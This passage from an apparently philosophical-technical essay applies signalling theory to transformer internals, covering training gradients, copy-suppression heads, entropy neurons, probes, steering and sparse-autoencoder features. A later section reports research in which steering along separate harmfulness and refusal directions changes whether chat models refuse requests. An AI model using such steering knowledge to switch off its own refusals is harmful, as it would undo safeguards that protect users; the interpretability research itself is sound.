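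Economic models make this interpretation easy because they give each receiver a belief and a separate aim. A neuron has only input weights, a threshold and output weights, and the model of a neuron doesn't specify which of these represent a belief and which represent an aim. The argument would apply more directly to a group of components that combined the shared signal with a separately represented goal.

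The results on honesty apply to a network only if its components have conflicting interests. If a writer and all its readers benefit from the same outcomes, the writer gains nothing by misleading any of them, so a second reader isn't needed to keep the signal honest.

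## How training fits a written direction to its readers

A signal can have functional content only if some process keeps it because of its effects. In a transformer, that process would have to be training.

Before training, a network's weights are random. As Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe training in *Making AI Intelligible*, the network produces an output, a scoring rule measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the error is the prediction loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The *gradient* of the loss shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and every training step moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction.

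Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training satisfies the teleosemantic requirement for a selection process. Training differs from natural selection, which tries out variants and keeps the ones that do better, because it calculates the effect of a small change and makes the change without trying alternatives. But functional content requires only that a signal's past effects explain why the network still produces it, and for many signals they do. Past effects don't explain everything in a trained network, because a weight that never affected the loss may stay close to its random starting value.

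Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out that a sender's behaviour and a receiver's behaviour partly explain each other, whatever process stabilises the signal. Training likewise adapts writers and readers to each other, but a writer may have to fit hundreds of readers.

### The gradient that reaches a write

Let ∇_c be the gradient of the loss with respect to what component c writes at some position. It is a vector pointing in the direction in which an addition to the write would raise the loss fastest. The write affects the loss directly, because it stays in the stream until the unembedding matrix reads it, and indirectly, because it changes what later components write. By the chain rule of calculus, these effects add up:

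∇_c = ∇_out + Σ_r J_rᵀ ∇_r

Here ∇_out is the gradient with respect to the final stream, r runs over the later components that read the write, and J_r is the matrix of derivatives of r's output with respect to the stream it reads. (A head that reads the write from several later positions contributes one term for each.) Since ∇_r is a sum of the same form over r's own readers, the formula covers every route from the write to the loss. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) derives a similar sum over all the paths by which one position affects later ones.

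When the reader is a neuron with input weights r, its term in the gradient is s·g′·r, where s is the rate at which the loss rises with the neuron's output and g′ is the slope of its activation function. The term is therefore parallel to the neuron's input weights, and it is close to zero if the neuron is far below its threshold.

The loss gradient for a reading neuron's input weights is s·g′·x, where s is the loss gradient at the neuron's output, g′ is the slope of its activation function, and x is the stream it reads. This gradient has no terms for other readers. The writer's gradient includes the same factor s·g′ for this neuron, but sums terms from every reader. Training therefore adjusts a writer to all its readers at once, and each reader to its own use of what it reads.

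### Readers that agree and readers that conflict

Suppose that a head writes a direction with an amplitude of 1, and that two readers each multiply this amplitude by a weight of 1. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between what the readers produce and what the rest of the network needs from them. A negative gradient means that a higher amplitude would reduce the loss:

| Needed from A | Needed from B | A's term | B's term | Gradient at the write |
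|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In the first case, a higher amplitude would improve both readers' outputs, so training raises it. In the second, the readers' gradient terms cancel, so training leaves the writer unchanged even though neither reader produces the right output.

In the second case, the readers' own weights still change: A's grows and B's shrinks. Once the two weights differ, the terms stop cancelling, so the amplitude also rises slightly. With very small training steps, the amplitude ends at about 1.08 and the weights at about 1.39 and 0.46. If the amplitude had stayed at 1, the loss would have fallen to zero with A's weight at 1.5 and B's at 0.5.

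Readers can therefore need different strengths of the same signal without lasting conflict. Conflict can remain if they need the signal in different texts. Suppose the head can set one amplitude for French and another for Catalan. Both readers should produce 1 in French, but in Catalan A should produce 1 and B should produce 0. With a single direction, no choice of amplitudes and weights gives all four outputs. The lowest possible loss is about 0.38, at which A produces 1.17 in French and 0.72 in Catalan, and B produces 0.72 and 0.45. The readers' terms then cancel in both languages, although all four outputs are wrong.

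A second direction would reduce this loss to zero. We should therefore expect training to split some directions whose readers have conflicting needs, if the benefit outweighs the extra interference between signals. The directions that many components still share after training may tend to suit all of them reasonably well, but the example also shows that a direction can stay shared even if it is a compromise between its readers' needs.

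There is evidence that the terms can nearly cancel in real models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that using gradients to estimate the effects of patching can badly underestimate a component's effect when its direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In Pythia-12B, the direct effects of two such components were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. To find such cases, the researchers set the gradient to zero at one later layer at a time, which removes that layer's terms from the sum and can stop the rest from cancelling. They tested a trained model on particular prompts, so we don't know whether the same terms cancelled during training.

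### Shaping readers and eavesdroppers

A *shaping reader* has influenced what the writer writes through its term in the writer's gradient. An *eavesdropper* uses a direction but contributes little or nothing to that gradient. Some bats find frogs by listening for their mating calls, but the bats' listening is not why the frogs call. Shea and colleagues' definition of functional content excludes the bats' use of the call because it counts only states in which both sender and receiver benefit.

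Wu and colleagues tested whether a transformer computes things at one position because later positions will need them, which they call *pre-caching*, or whether later positions just use whatever was useful at the earlier one, which they call *breadcrumbs*. In their *myopic* training, later positions read a copy of the earlier stream that passes no gradient back. Training can still adapt the heads that read the copy, but it adapts the writer only to improve the prediction at the writer's own position.

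In the "Harry Potter" example, both the neuron and the induction head would shape the previous-token head in ordinary training. In myopic training, only the neuron would. The induction head reads from a later position, so it would use the previous-token head's output without affecting what that head learns to write.

Wu and colleagues first tried an artificial task in which a value is useless at one position but needed at later ones. The model receives a random number x at each position. At some positions it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and at the others it just repeats the current number. Ordinary two-layer models learned to compute sin(10x) at every position in advance, evidently because later positions would read it. When 30% of positions called for the sum, their loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs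 zero.

The results for ordinary text were very different. A model with the architecture of GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a model with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. This suggests that a reader can depend heavily on a signal that would have been much the same without that reader, although the texts were only 64 tokens long and pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

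A *probe* is the extreme case of an eavesdropper because it has no influence at all on the writer. It is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network, leaving the network's weights unchanged. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, a probe may rely on information that the network doesn't use. Fine-tuning can also add eavesdroppers to a model if developers freeze the original weights and train only new components. These can't change how the original components write, though they may alter the model's behaviour.

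It is hard to tell from a finished model which readers shaped a writer and which only use its signal. A reader's contribution to the writer's gradient shrinks as the reader's output approaches what the rest of the network needs, so a reader that strongly shaped the writer may contribute almost nothing by the end of training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that once its models had finished learning, gradient-based scores for components were negatively correlated with the measured effects of patching them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two measures for individual connections between components and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27). To find out whether a reader shaped a writer, researchers would have to track the gradients throughout training or retrain the model with that reader's gradient blocked.

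### Writers and readers that develop together

In the example with two readers, the writer's gradient is proportional to the readers' weights, and the readers' gradients are proportional to the amplitude. If the weights and the amplitude are all close to zero, none of them changes much. Training therefore does little to make a component start writing a signal that no component reads, or start reading one that no component writes.

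Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer to label images. Each sequence contained two labelled images, followed by a third image from one of the same two classes for the model to label. The labels were random in each sequence, so the model could succeed only by finding the matching image and copying its label. The loss plateaued for a long time, then fell suddenly as induction heads formed. Three previous-token heads fed into the induction heads, and any one of the three was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy.

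To see how the parts depended on each other, the researchers fixed some of them in their final form from the start of training. With the first layer's part fixed, the sudden fall in loss came after about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they fixed everything involved in finding the matching image, the model had to learn only the copying, and the loss fell smoothly from the start. The slow start and sudden improvement therefore seem to happen because several parts have to develop together, the kind of mutual adjustment that Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe.

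### Can parts of one network be senders and receivers?

Some philosophers doubt that the parts of a brain can be senders and receivers, and their arguments also apply to transformers. Artiga replies to two of them, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*.

Cao argued in 2012 that a receiver must be able to act on the world in ways that affect its own outcomes. A neuron can't do this, because its world "consists entirely of more neurons and the supporting cells around them". Even large groups of neurons in sensory areas usually affect the muscles only through other parts of the brain. In 2013, Godfrey-Smith raised a different problem. We could describe a neuron's firing as a signal, as the receipt of a signal or as the sending of another one, depending on how we divide up the brain.

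An attention head likewise acts only on the residual stream. We could treat a head, a layer or half the network as the receiver.

Artiga replies to Godfrey-Smith that neuroscientists already use evidence to decide such questions. For example, they disagree about which of two brain areas does the first stage of face recognition and passes its output to the other. Some patients with damage to one area can still recognise that something is a face, which counts against the view that this area comes first.

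In reply to Cao, Artiga uses a game by Skyrms in which one player observes the state, a second passes on a signal and a third acts. All three get the same payoff, and evolution can lead them to a signalling system. The second player has a function in that system even though it neither observes the state nor takes the final action. This seems a good answer for transformers too, since the gradient passes back along chains of components in the same way.

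Artiga's first difficulty, however, is that connections in the brain are many-to-many, whereas the basic model has one sender and one receiver. Artiga answers with another of Skyrms's games, which has two senders and one receiver. There are four states. One sender can only tell states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4, and the other can only tell states 1 and 3 from states 2 and 4. The receiver has to combine their signals to find the right act, much as some cells in the brain combine signals from both ears to locate a sound.

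Artiga concludes that teleosemantics can account for multiple senders and receivers, but the paper doesn't model one sender with several receivers. This omission matters because a broadcast signal may persist because of several different responses. In the paper's game with two senders, each signal has only one receiver, and only that receiver's response can explain why the signal persists. Skyrms's teamwork game does have several receivers, but its sender addresses each of them separately. Artiga also says the paper doesn't address what determines a representation's content.

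The gradient formula fills part of this gap by showing how training can select one write for its effects on several readers at once. It doesn't solve Godfrey-Smith's problem, because it holds whether we count neurons, heads or whole layers as the readers. If we treat A and B in the second row of the table as a single reader, their terms of −1 and +1 become one term of zero. Our description then no longer includes the conflict between two shaping readers, although the network hasn't changed.

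Planer and Godfrey-Smith suggest that cases fit the sender-receiver model to different degrees, and that one reason a case may be marginal is that the sender and receiver aren't clearly separate. Heads and neurons are fairly separate, because each has its own weights, which training adjusts separately. A probe fits the model less well as a receiver, because it adapts to the writer without the writer ever adapting to it.

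### What a shared loss settles

According to Artiga, Cao distinguishes three kinds of reward for a neuron: local benefits such as nutrients, the success of a group of neurons it belongs to, and the reproduction of the whole organism. Artiga notes that these can conflict, because a neuron might gain a local reward without benefiting the organism. A transformer's components have no such separate rewards if a single loss determines how all their weights change.

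If every component's payoff is a lower loss, the components have complete common interest, at least by one standard measure. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe this measure as a comparison of how sender and receiver rank the possible acts in each state. Here the two rankings are always identical, because both follow the same loss.

This conclusion holds because we chose to treat the loss as each component's payoff, so we learn little from it about what the components do. The players in Lewis's game also have identical payoffs, and they can still get stuck in an equilibrium where signals carry no information. A shared loss also doesn't mean that all readers need the same signal. In the example with French and Catalan, training would make B's output less accurate whenever A's output gained more accuracy than B's lost.

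Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that different mechanisms can even compete under a shared loss. They used a similar task with labelled images, but each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. At first the model mostly copied the label of the matching image. Later it relied on the memorised label, but only when that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. As the second strategy slowly developed, it helped the first to emerge and then replaced it.

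Both strategies used the same heads in the second layer. When the researchers gave earlier versions of the model the second-layer weights from the end of training, its behaviour hardly changed, except in the very earliest versions. The difference between the strategies came from the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position. The readers' weights stayed almost the same while the signals they received came to depend on different things, so we can't determine from a reader's weights alone what state a signal corresponds to.

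## Directions that trained models read in more than one way

Words that have occurred once in a text often occur again, so the "love" in "All's fair in love and" is some evidence that the next word is also "love", but "war" is a better prediction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small that works against predictions like "love". The head reads the same writes to the residual stream that raise the word's probability, and lowers that probability in response.

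### A prediction that a later head suppresses

The unembedding matrix has one row for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised final stream. Earlier components that predict "love" therefore write in the direction of the row for "love". If only the unembedding read this direction, the sole effect would be to raise the score for "love".

Head 7 in layer 10 (10.7) also reads this direction. At "and", the direction enters the head's query, which matches the key at the earlier "love". The head so attends to that position and writes a vector that lowers the score for "love".

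McDougall and colleagues first tested this on the weights alone. They set the head's query input to the unembedding row of one token at a time and compared the resulting query with every token's key. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the token's own key. They also calculated what the head writes when it attends to each token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

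To measure how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary text this explains, they kept only its output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered each token's own score. This reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions. The same kind of procedure also reproduced more than half the effect of many other heads, which makes the 76.9% less impressive.

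Head 10.7 and the unembedding read the same write, but along directions that only partly overlap. When the researchers made the head's attention to each earlier token depend only on the stream's amplitude along that token's unembedding row, it reproduced just 25% of the effect. Adjustments such as including the rows of closely related words raised this to 61%. Components that predict a word also write something perpendicular to its row, and the head relies on that too.

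The shared direction is imperative for the unembedding by Chen's sufficiency test, because its amplitude alone determines how much it adds to the score for "love", apart from normalisation. It is indicative for head 10.7, because the head can respond only if "love" occurs earlier in the text. Lewis's test of who deliberates gives the same results, since only softmax comes after the unembedding, while head 10.7 still searches the text after reading the direction.

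The result of the information test depends on what we count as the state. If the state is which word the earlier components favour, the signal identifies the state and determines the unembedding's response, so it is neutral for the unembedding. For head 10.7, it identifies the state but doesn't determine the response, so it is indicative. If the state is which word actually comes next, the signal doesn't identify it. The signal is then imperative for the unembedding, because it determines only the response. The test gives no clear answer for the head, because the signal does neither.

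The functional contents are almost opposites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "love" really comes next in 70% of the texts where earlier components strongly favour it. Treating all other words as one outcome, the prediction losses might be:

| Components that read the signal | Probability given to "love" | Loss if "love" comes next | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
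| Unembedding only | 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Unembedding and head 10.7 | 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 |

The unembedding's use of the signal reduces the loss by 2.20 when "love" comes next and increases it by the same amount when it doesn't, for an average reduction of 0.88. Head 10.7's use increases the loss by 0.25 when "love" comes next and reduces it by 1.10 when it doesn't, for an average reduction of 0.15. Training would favour both uses. But the functional content is "'love' comes next" for the unembedding and "'love' doesn't come next" for the head, because those are the cases in which each use reduces the loss.

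The real head's effects are consistent with this. It makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. It also improves predictions on average, but worsens them for almost as many tokens as it improves.

A further group of heads responds to the same writes in the task with John and Mary, where mover heads copy "Mary" into the prediction. *Backup heads* can copy "Mary" too, but they do so mainly when the mover heads don't:

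| Reader | Response when the mover heads predict "Mary" more strongly | Resulting change in the score for "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Adds more to the score | Up |
| Head 10.7 | Attends more to "Mary" and suppresses it more | Down |
| Backup heads | Attend less to "Mary" and copy it less | Down |

When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main mover heads, later heads compensated for part of the loss. Head 10.7 and a similar head in layer 11 accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they no longer had a prediction to suppress.

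The researchers then changed only what the later heads received in their queries. Most backup heads responded in much the same way even when the change left out the unembedding direction for "Mary". These heads seem to read a different part of the mover heads' output, which would make this a case of separate signals within one write. The direction that the unembedding and head 10.7 share is the clearest example of a single direction with opposed uses.

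There is less evidence from other models. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that did best on the attention test were among the three that worked most strongly against the correct name. The Pythia models showed weaker signs of copy suppression.

### Neurons that lower confidence in every word

Head 10.7 lowers the score of a particular word. Some neurons in the last layer make a model less confident whatever word it is predicting, and they do it by writing where the unembedding barely reads. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these *entropy neurons* work. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the vocabulary.)

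About a dozen of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's stream have almost no effect on the scores through the unembedding matrix. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those dimensions, with unusually large output weights. Their output lengthens the stream. The final normalisation subtracts the stream's mean, then divides the result by a number proportional to its length.

For example, suppose the stream has length 10 and gives three words scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are then about 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3, the total length becomes 20 and the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, but the probabilities are much closer together.

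Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing a neuron at its average activation and measuring how much the loss changed. They then repeated the experiment with the normalisation factor frozen at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the loss only through the unembedding. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, only a small fraction of the effect remained once the factor was frozen.

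The neurons' inputs come partly from induction heads. The researchers gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy. The model normally becomes much more confident during the copy, and neuron 11.2378 limits this increase. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to 70%. They also forced the three strongest induction heads to attend to the first token, where inactive heads often attend. This brought the neuron's activation close to its level before the repetition began.

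The output of an induction head therefore seems to have two opposing effects. The unembedding converts it into a higher score for the word that followed last time, and the neuron responds to it by lowering the confidence of the prediction. The experiment doesn't establish whether both effects depend on the same direction.

The entropy neuron's own output is a better candidate for a purely imperative signal. It always reduces the model's confidence, whatever the text is about and whatever activated the neuron, and no further component has to interpret it. It therefore counts as imperative on the tests for sufficiency, deliberation and information.

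The size of the response, however, also depends on the length of the stream. Adding a perpendicular write of length 17.3 to a stream of length 10 halves the scores, but adding it to one of length 30 reduces them by only 13%. Whether normalisation counts as a reader is also debatable, since it has no input weights that pick out a direction, and any perpendicular write of the same length would have the same effect.

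Neuron 11.2378 slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its signal therefore has functional content about a state, something like "this prediction is wrong", although the instruction "be less confident" describes its effect more directly.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also found neurons that change confidence through the unembedding, by moving predictions towards or away from overall word frequencies. Models can therefore lower their confidence through different parts of the stream.

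### Components that erase a signal

A later component can also read a signal and remove it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues suggested that networks might do this to free space in a crowded stream.

In gelu-4l, a small four-layer transformer, a head in layer 0 writes a vector that remains in the stream throughout layer 1, and six heads in layer 2 then cancel about 90% of it. Subtracting the vector from only the value inputs of the heads in layer 2 removes most of the cancellation. The six heads are therefore responding to the vector rather than writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

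If the attention of these heads is fixed, the signal is imperative for them by the sufficiency test, because the amplitude they copy determines how much they remove. Its functional content is harder to specify. If erasure is useful because it frees space, it should be useful whatever the signal stood for. A direction could mean "this text is French" to the components that read it early on, but the reason later heads erase it need not be specific to French text.

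Erasure also limits which layers receive a signal. Suppose a head in layer 0 writes a direction with an amplitude of 2, and heads in layer 2 then add −1.8 in the same direction. Components in layer 1 receive the full signal, while those in layer 3 receive an amplitude of only 0.2, so later layers can use the direction for something else. The head in layer 0 still can't send different signals to two components in layer 1.

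We don't know how common such targeted erasure is in larger models. McDougall and colleagues deleted each token's original embedding from GPT-2 small's stream after the first MLP layer, and the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers evidently don't need the embedding in its original form. Oskin found that the bottom two layers of a model with the same architecture erase the input token from the directions that correspond to vocabulary and store it elsewhere. A write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, compared with up to eight tenths for one made in the last third.

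Across eighteen models with up to 7 billion parameters, Oskin also added up all the contributions that push against the token the model predicts. Their total was typically seven times the net push in its favour. Oskin attributes this to maintaining the stream rather than to a rival prediction. This much cancellation could involve many components like head 10.7 and the erasing heads, but it isn't evidence that they are common, because many contributions may cancel without any component having responded to another.

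### Harmfulness and refusal

In these examples, components use the same write in different ways. A network can also use separate directions for a description and an instruction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that chat models do this when deciding whether to refuse a request.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal usually occur together. To separate them, the researchers looked at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the stream at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens.

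Zhao and colleagues found that when a model later accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. They took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, and reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2.

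Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so this test alone doesn't show that the directions differ in content. So the researchers described what a user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. With this prompt, an ordinary refusal would be "No", while a judgement that the request is harmful would be "Certainly".

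When asked whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction didn't change it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering along the refusal direction generally doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

The cake example doesn't establish this by itself, because "No" is also a word used to refuse, and the refusal direction might have pushed the model towards it whatever the model judged. In an example with a harmful request, Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". So the direction appears to trigger words of refusal even when they give the wrong answer.

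The two directions fit the distinction between indicative and imperative content well. The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal when the user makes a request and to "Certainly" when the user asks about harm, so later components must combine it with the question. Under the sufficiency test, it is indicative if we treat the rest of the network as a single reader. The refusal direction makes words of refusal more likely in both settings, so it is much closer to an imperative.

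*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) suggests that later components may read a signal describing harm and write one that directs the response. In six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers identified heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, that attend more to a word if it makes a request harmful. Later neurons and heads write along a refusal direction. When the researchers silenced the earlier heads, the later heads wrote less along that direction.

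*HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are closely coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late layers, with a similar pattern in five model families. A single signal might still serve both functions in the middle layers.

Some evidence also suggests that refusing and judging use different parts of what a model represents. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took 42 pairs of matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements, and copied activity from one request in each pair to the other, but only along a chosen number of directions that represent moral content. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how far this moved the model towards the source request's refusal decision and towards its moral judgement, each as a share of the effect of copying everything.

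In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, three directions transferred 0.46 of the effect on judgement and 0.27 of the effect on refusal. With sixteen directions, the share rose to 0.66 for judgement but was 0.24 for refusal, still close to the 0.33 that a single harm direction could transfer. Judgement seems to draw on broader moral content than refusal does, although both decisions had access to the same material.

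This result is tentative. Reblitz-Richardson gives no confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal at any particular number of directions. A related measure of the difference was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The result also doesn't hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where the figures were 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, so both seem to draw on much the same content.

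### What a probe finds

Researchers often use a probe to look for a direction's meaning, but the probe may rely on information that the network doesn't use. A direction that separates two kinds of text very well may be a poor choice for changing what the model does.

A small example shows why. Suppose two kinds of text differ on average by 2 in one dimension of the stream and by 1 in another. Within each kind, the standard deviation is 2 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second. The best linear probe relies mostly on the second dimension, because it is much less noisy. A neuron might still read only the first:

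| Direction | Components | Gap between the two kinds of text, in standard deviations | Change in the neuron's input per unit of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Best probe | (0.12, 0.99) | 2.24 | 0.12 |

The probe's direction separates the texts better but has much less effect on the neuron. The dimension the probe relies on does carry information about the text, although this neuron doesn't use that information.

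Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes, given by

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how much texts of the same kind vary, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula favours dimensions with little variation, as the best probe does. When λ is very large, variation stops mattering and the result is simply the direction of Δμ.

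The experiments tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on truthfulness and sentiment. A stronger push can have a larger effect simply because it disturbs the model more, so the experiments compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was. The exact position of the best steering direction was less consistent and depended on the concept, the layer and the texts.

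Two other recent papers report similar results. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions, such as a request for both JSON and plain text. The direction that best separated the cases had a steering score of 0.156, compared with 0.530 for an average of several probes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that can strongly affect later computation. This improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, and the probes detected the concepts almost as well as before.

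A probe therefore gives us part of a signal's informational content, namely how its amplitude changes the probabilities of states. It can't distinguish an indicative signal from an imperative one, because it doesn't measure responses to the signal. For example, the refusal direction must correlate strongly with harmful requests, since those are mostly what models refuse, so a researcher who trained a probe only on typical examples could easily mistake the direction for a description of harm.

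### Features that detect and features that drive output

*Sparse autoencoders* are networks that split a model's activations into features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that a feature rarely both activates on text about a topic and makes the model write about that topic when amplified. Researchers often label a feature by the text that activates it and then expect amplifying it to have the matching effect.

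For each feature, they first listed the 20 tokens whose scores would rise most if the unembedding matrix read the feature's direction immediately. A feature's *input score* is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. To get its *output score*, they amplified the feature after a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and measured how much the list's highest-ranked token gained in rank and probability.

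A feature in layer 8 of one of the models studied responds to the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair.

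The researchers sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Features in the first half of each network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. In the middle, both scores tended to be low.

A few features scored highly on both. One responds to "contact" and, when amplified, makes the model write "lenses". We could read it as the statement "this word is 'contact'" or the instruction "say 'lenses'", so it is plausibly a pushmi-pullyu representation. These mixed features tended to promote words that often follow the words that activate them. Arad and colleagues suggest that mixed features may be less suitable for steering.

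Selecting features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a standard comparison of steering methods. In the larger model, selection raised the score of Arad and colleagues' features from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20, an increase of 86%, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, an increase of 21%. They describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that earlier researchers had reported. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't the best ones for producing it.

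The distinction between features that detect inputs and features that drive output does not match the one between indicative and imperative signals, because the output score measures only a feature's effect on the model's final predictions. A feature in layer 8 could determine how a neuron in layer 9 responds, and so be imperative for that neuron, yet have an output score of zero. The low scores in the middle layers may mean that the features there mostly affect other components.

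### Changing the signal for one reader

Steering shows that a direction affects a model's behaviour, but it changes the input of every later reader at once. Suppose an experimenter adds the direction for "love" to GPT-2 small's stream before layer 10, in a text that already contains the word. If this raises the score for "love" by 3 through the unembedding and lowers it by 1.2 through head 10.7, the measured effect is 1.8. A single reader with a weaker response would produce the same result. Repeating the test in a text without "love" would give 3, but the experimenter would have to suspect that an earlier occurrence mattered to think of trying it.

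Path patching could separate the two effects by changing the signal for one reader at a time. McDougall and colleagues did something similar by editing only the queries of later heads. Stolfo and colleagues froze the normalisation factor, which blocked one of the two routes by which a neuron affects the output. The evidence that components use a signal in opposed or unusual ways comes largely from such experiments. A probe could have found the direction for "love" without revealing that a head counteracts it.

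The evidence on harmfulness is less specific because it comes from steering. Adding the harmfulness direction changed both whether a model refused and how it answered a question about harm, but this doesn't show which components were responsible. One component might read the direction and pass on a single judgement that affects both, or separate groups of components might read it, one producing refusals and the other producing answers. Researchers could test this by changing the harmfulness direction only for the heads that write the refusal signal. If refusals changed and the answers about harm didn't, the direction would have at least two readers that use it differently.

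## Arguments that a shared direction has a single content

The harmfulness direction could have the single content "this request is harmful" even if some components read it to produce refusals and others read it to answer questions about harm. Four arguments support the more general view that a direction with several readers has a single content, but they sometimes imply different contents.

### The same information for every reader

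The simplest argument starts from what the readers have in common:

1. All the readers of a direction receive the same amplitude.
2. What the amplitude reveals about the world depends on when the writers produce it, and not on which component reads it.
3. No reader can extract more information from the amplitude than it carries.
4. The content of the direction is the information that its amplitude carries about the world.
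5. The direction therefore has one content, which is the same for every reader.

Premise 1 holds for heads in the same layer but can fail between layers, because a component in between may erase part of the signal. Premise 2 follows from the usual definition of informational content. As Shea and colleagues point out, a signal's informational content about states depends only on how likely the states are and on the sender's rule for choosing signals, not on the receiver.

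Premise 3 resembles a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let S be the state of the world, A the amplitude and Y a reader's response. If the state affects Y only through A, then

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; A)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. On the ship with a single bell, for example, the rings carry 2 bits about the state, and the engineer and the helmsman each use 1.

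But most readers have other inputs, so the state can also affect their responses through those. Suppose the amplitude is +1 if the current word is French and −1 if it is English, and the rest of the text is equally likely to be in either language whatever the word is. The amplitude alone carries 0 bits about whether the word is foreign to its text, because half the French words are and so are half the English ones. Combined with the language of the text, it carries 1 bit, so a reader that receives both can always determine whether the word is foreign. (Logicians call this relation "exclusive or": the word is foreign if either the word or the text is French, but not both.)

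*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different fields understand representation, gives the more extreme case of an encrypted file. We could say that the file represents its original contents only for someone who has the key.

A defender of the argument can reply that the direction means "this word is French" to every reader, and that one reader derives something further from it. This reply works well for the two-language example but less well for encryption. Suppose an encrypted bit is 1 if the message bit and a random key bit differ, and 0 if they match. By itself, the encrypted bit shows only whether the other two match. We could call that its single content, but people use an encrypted file to recover the message.

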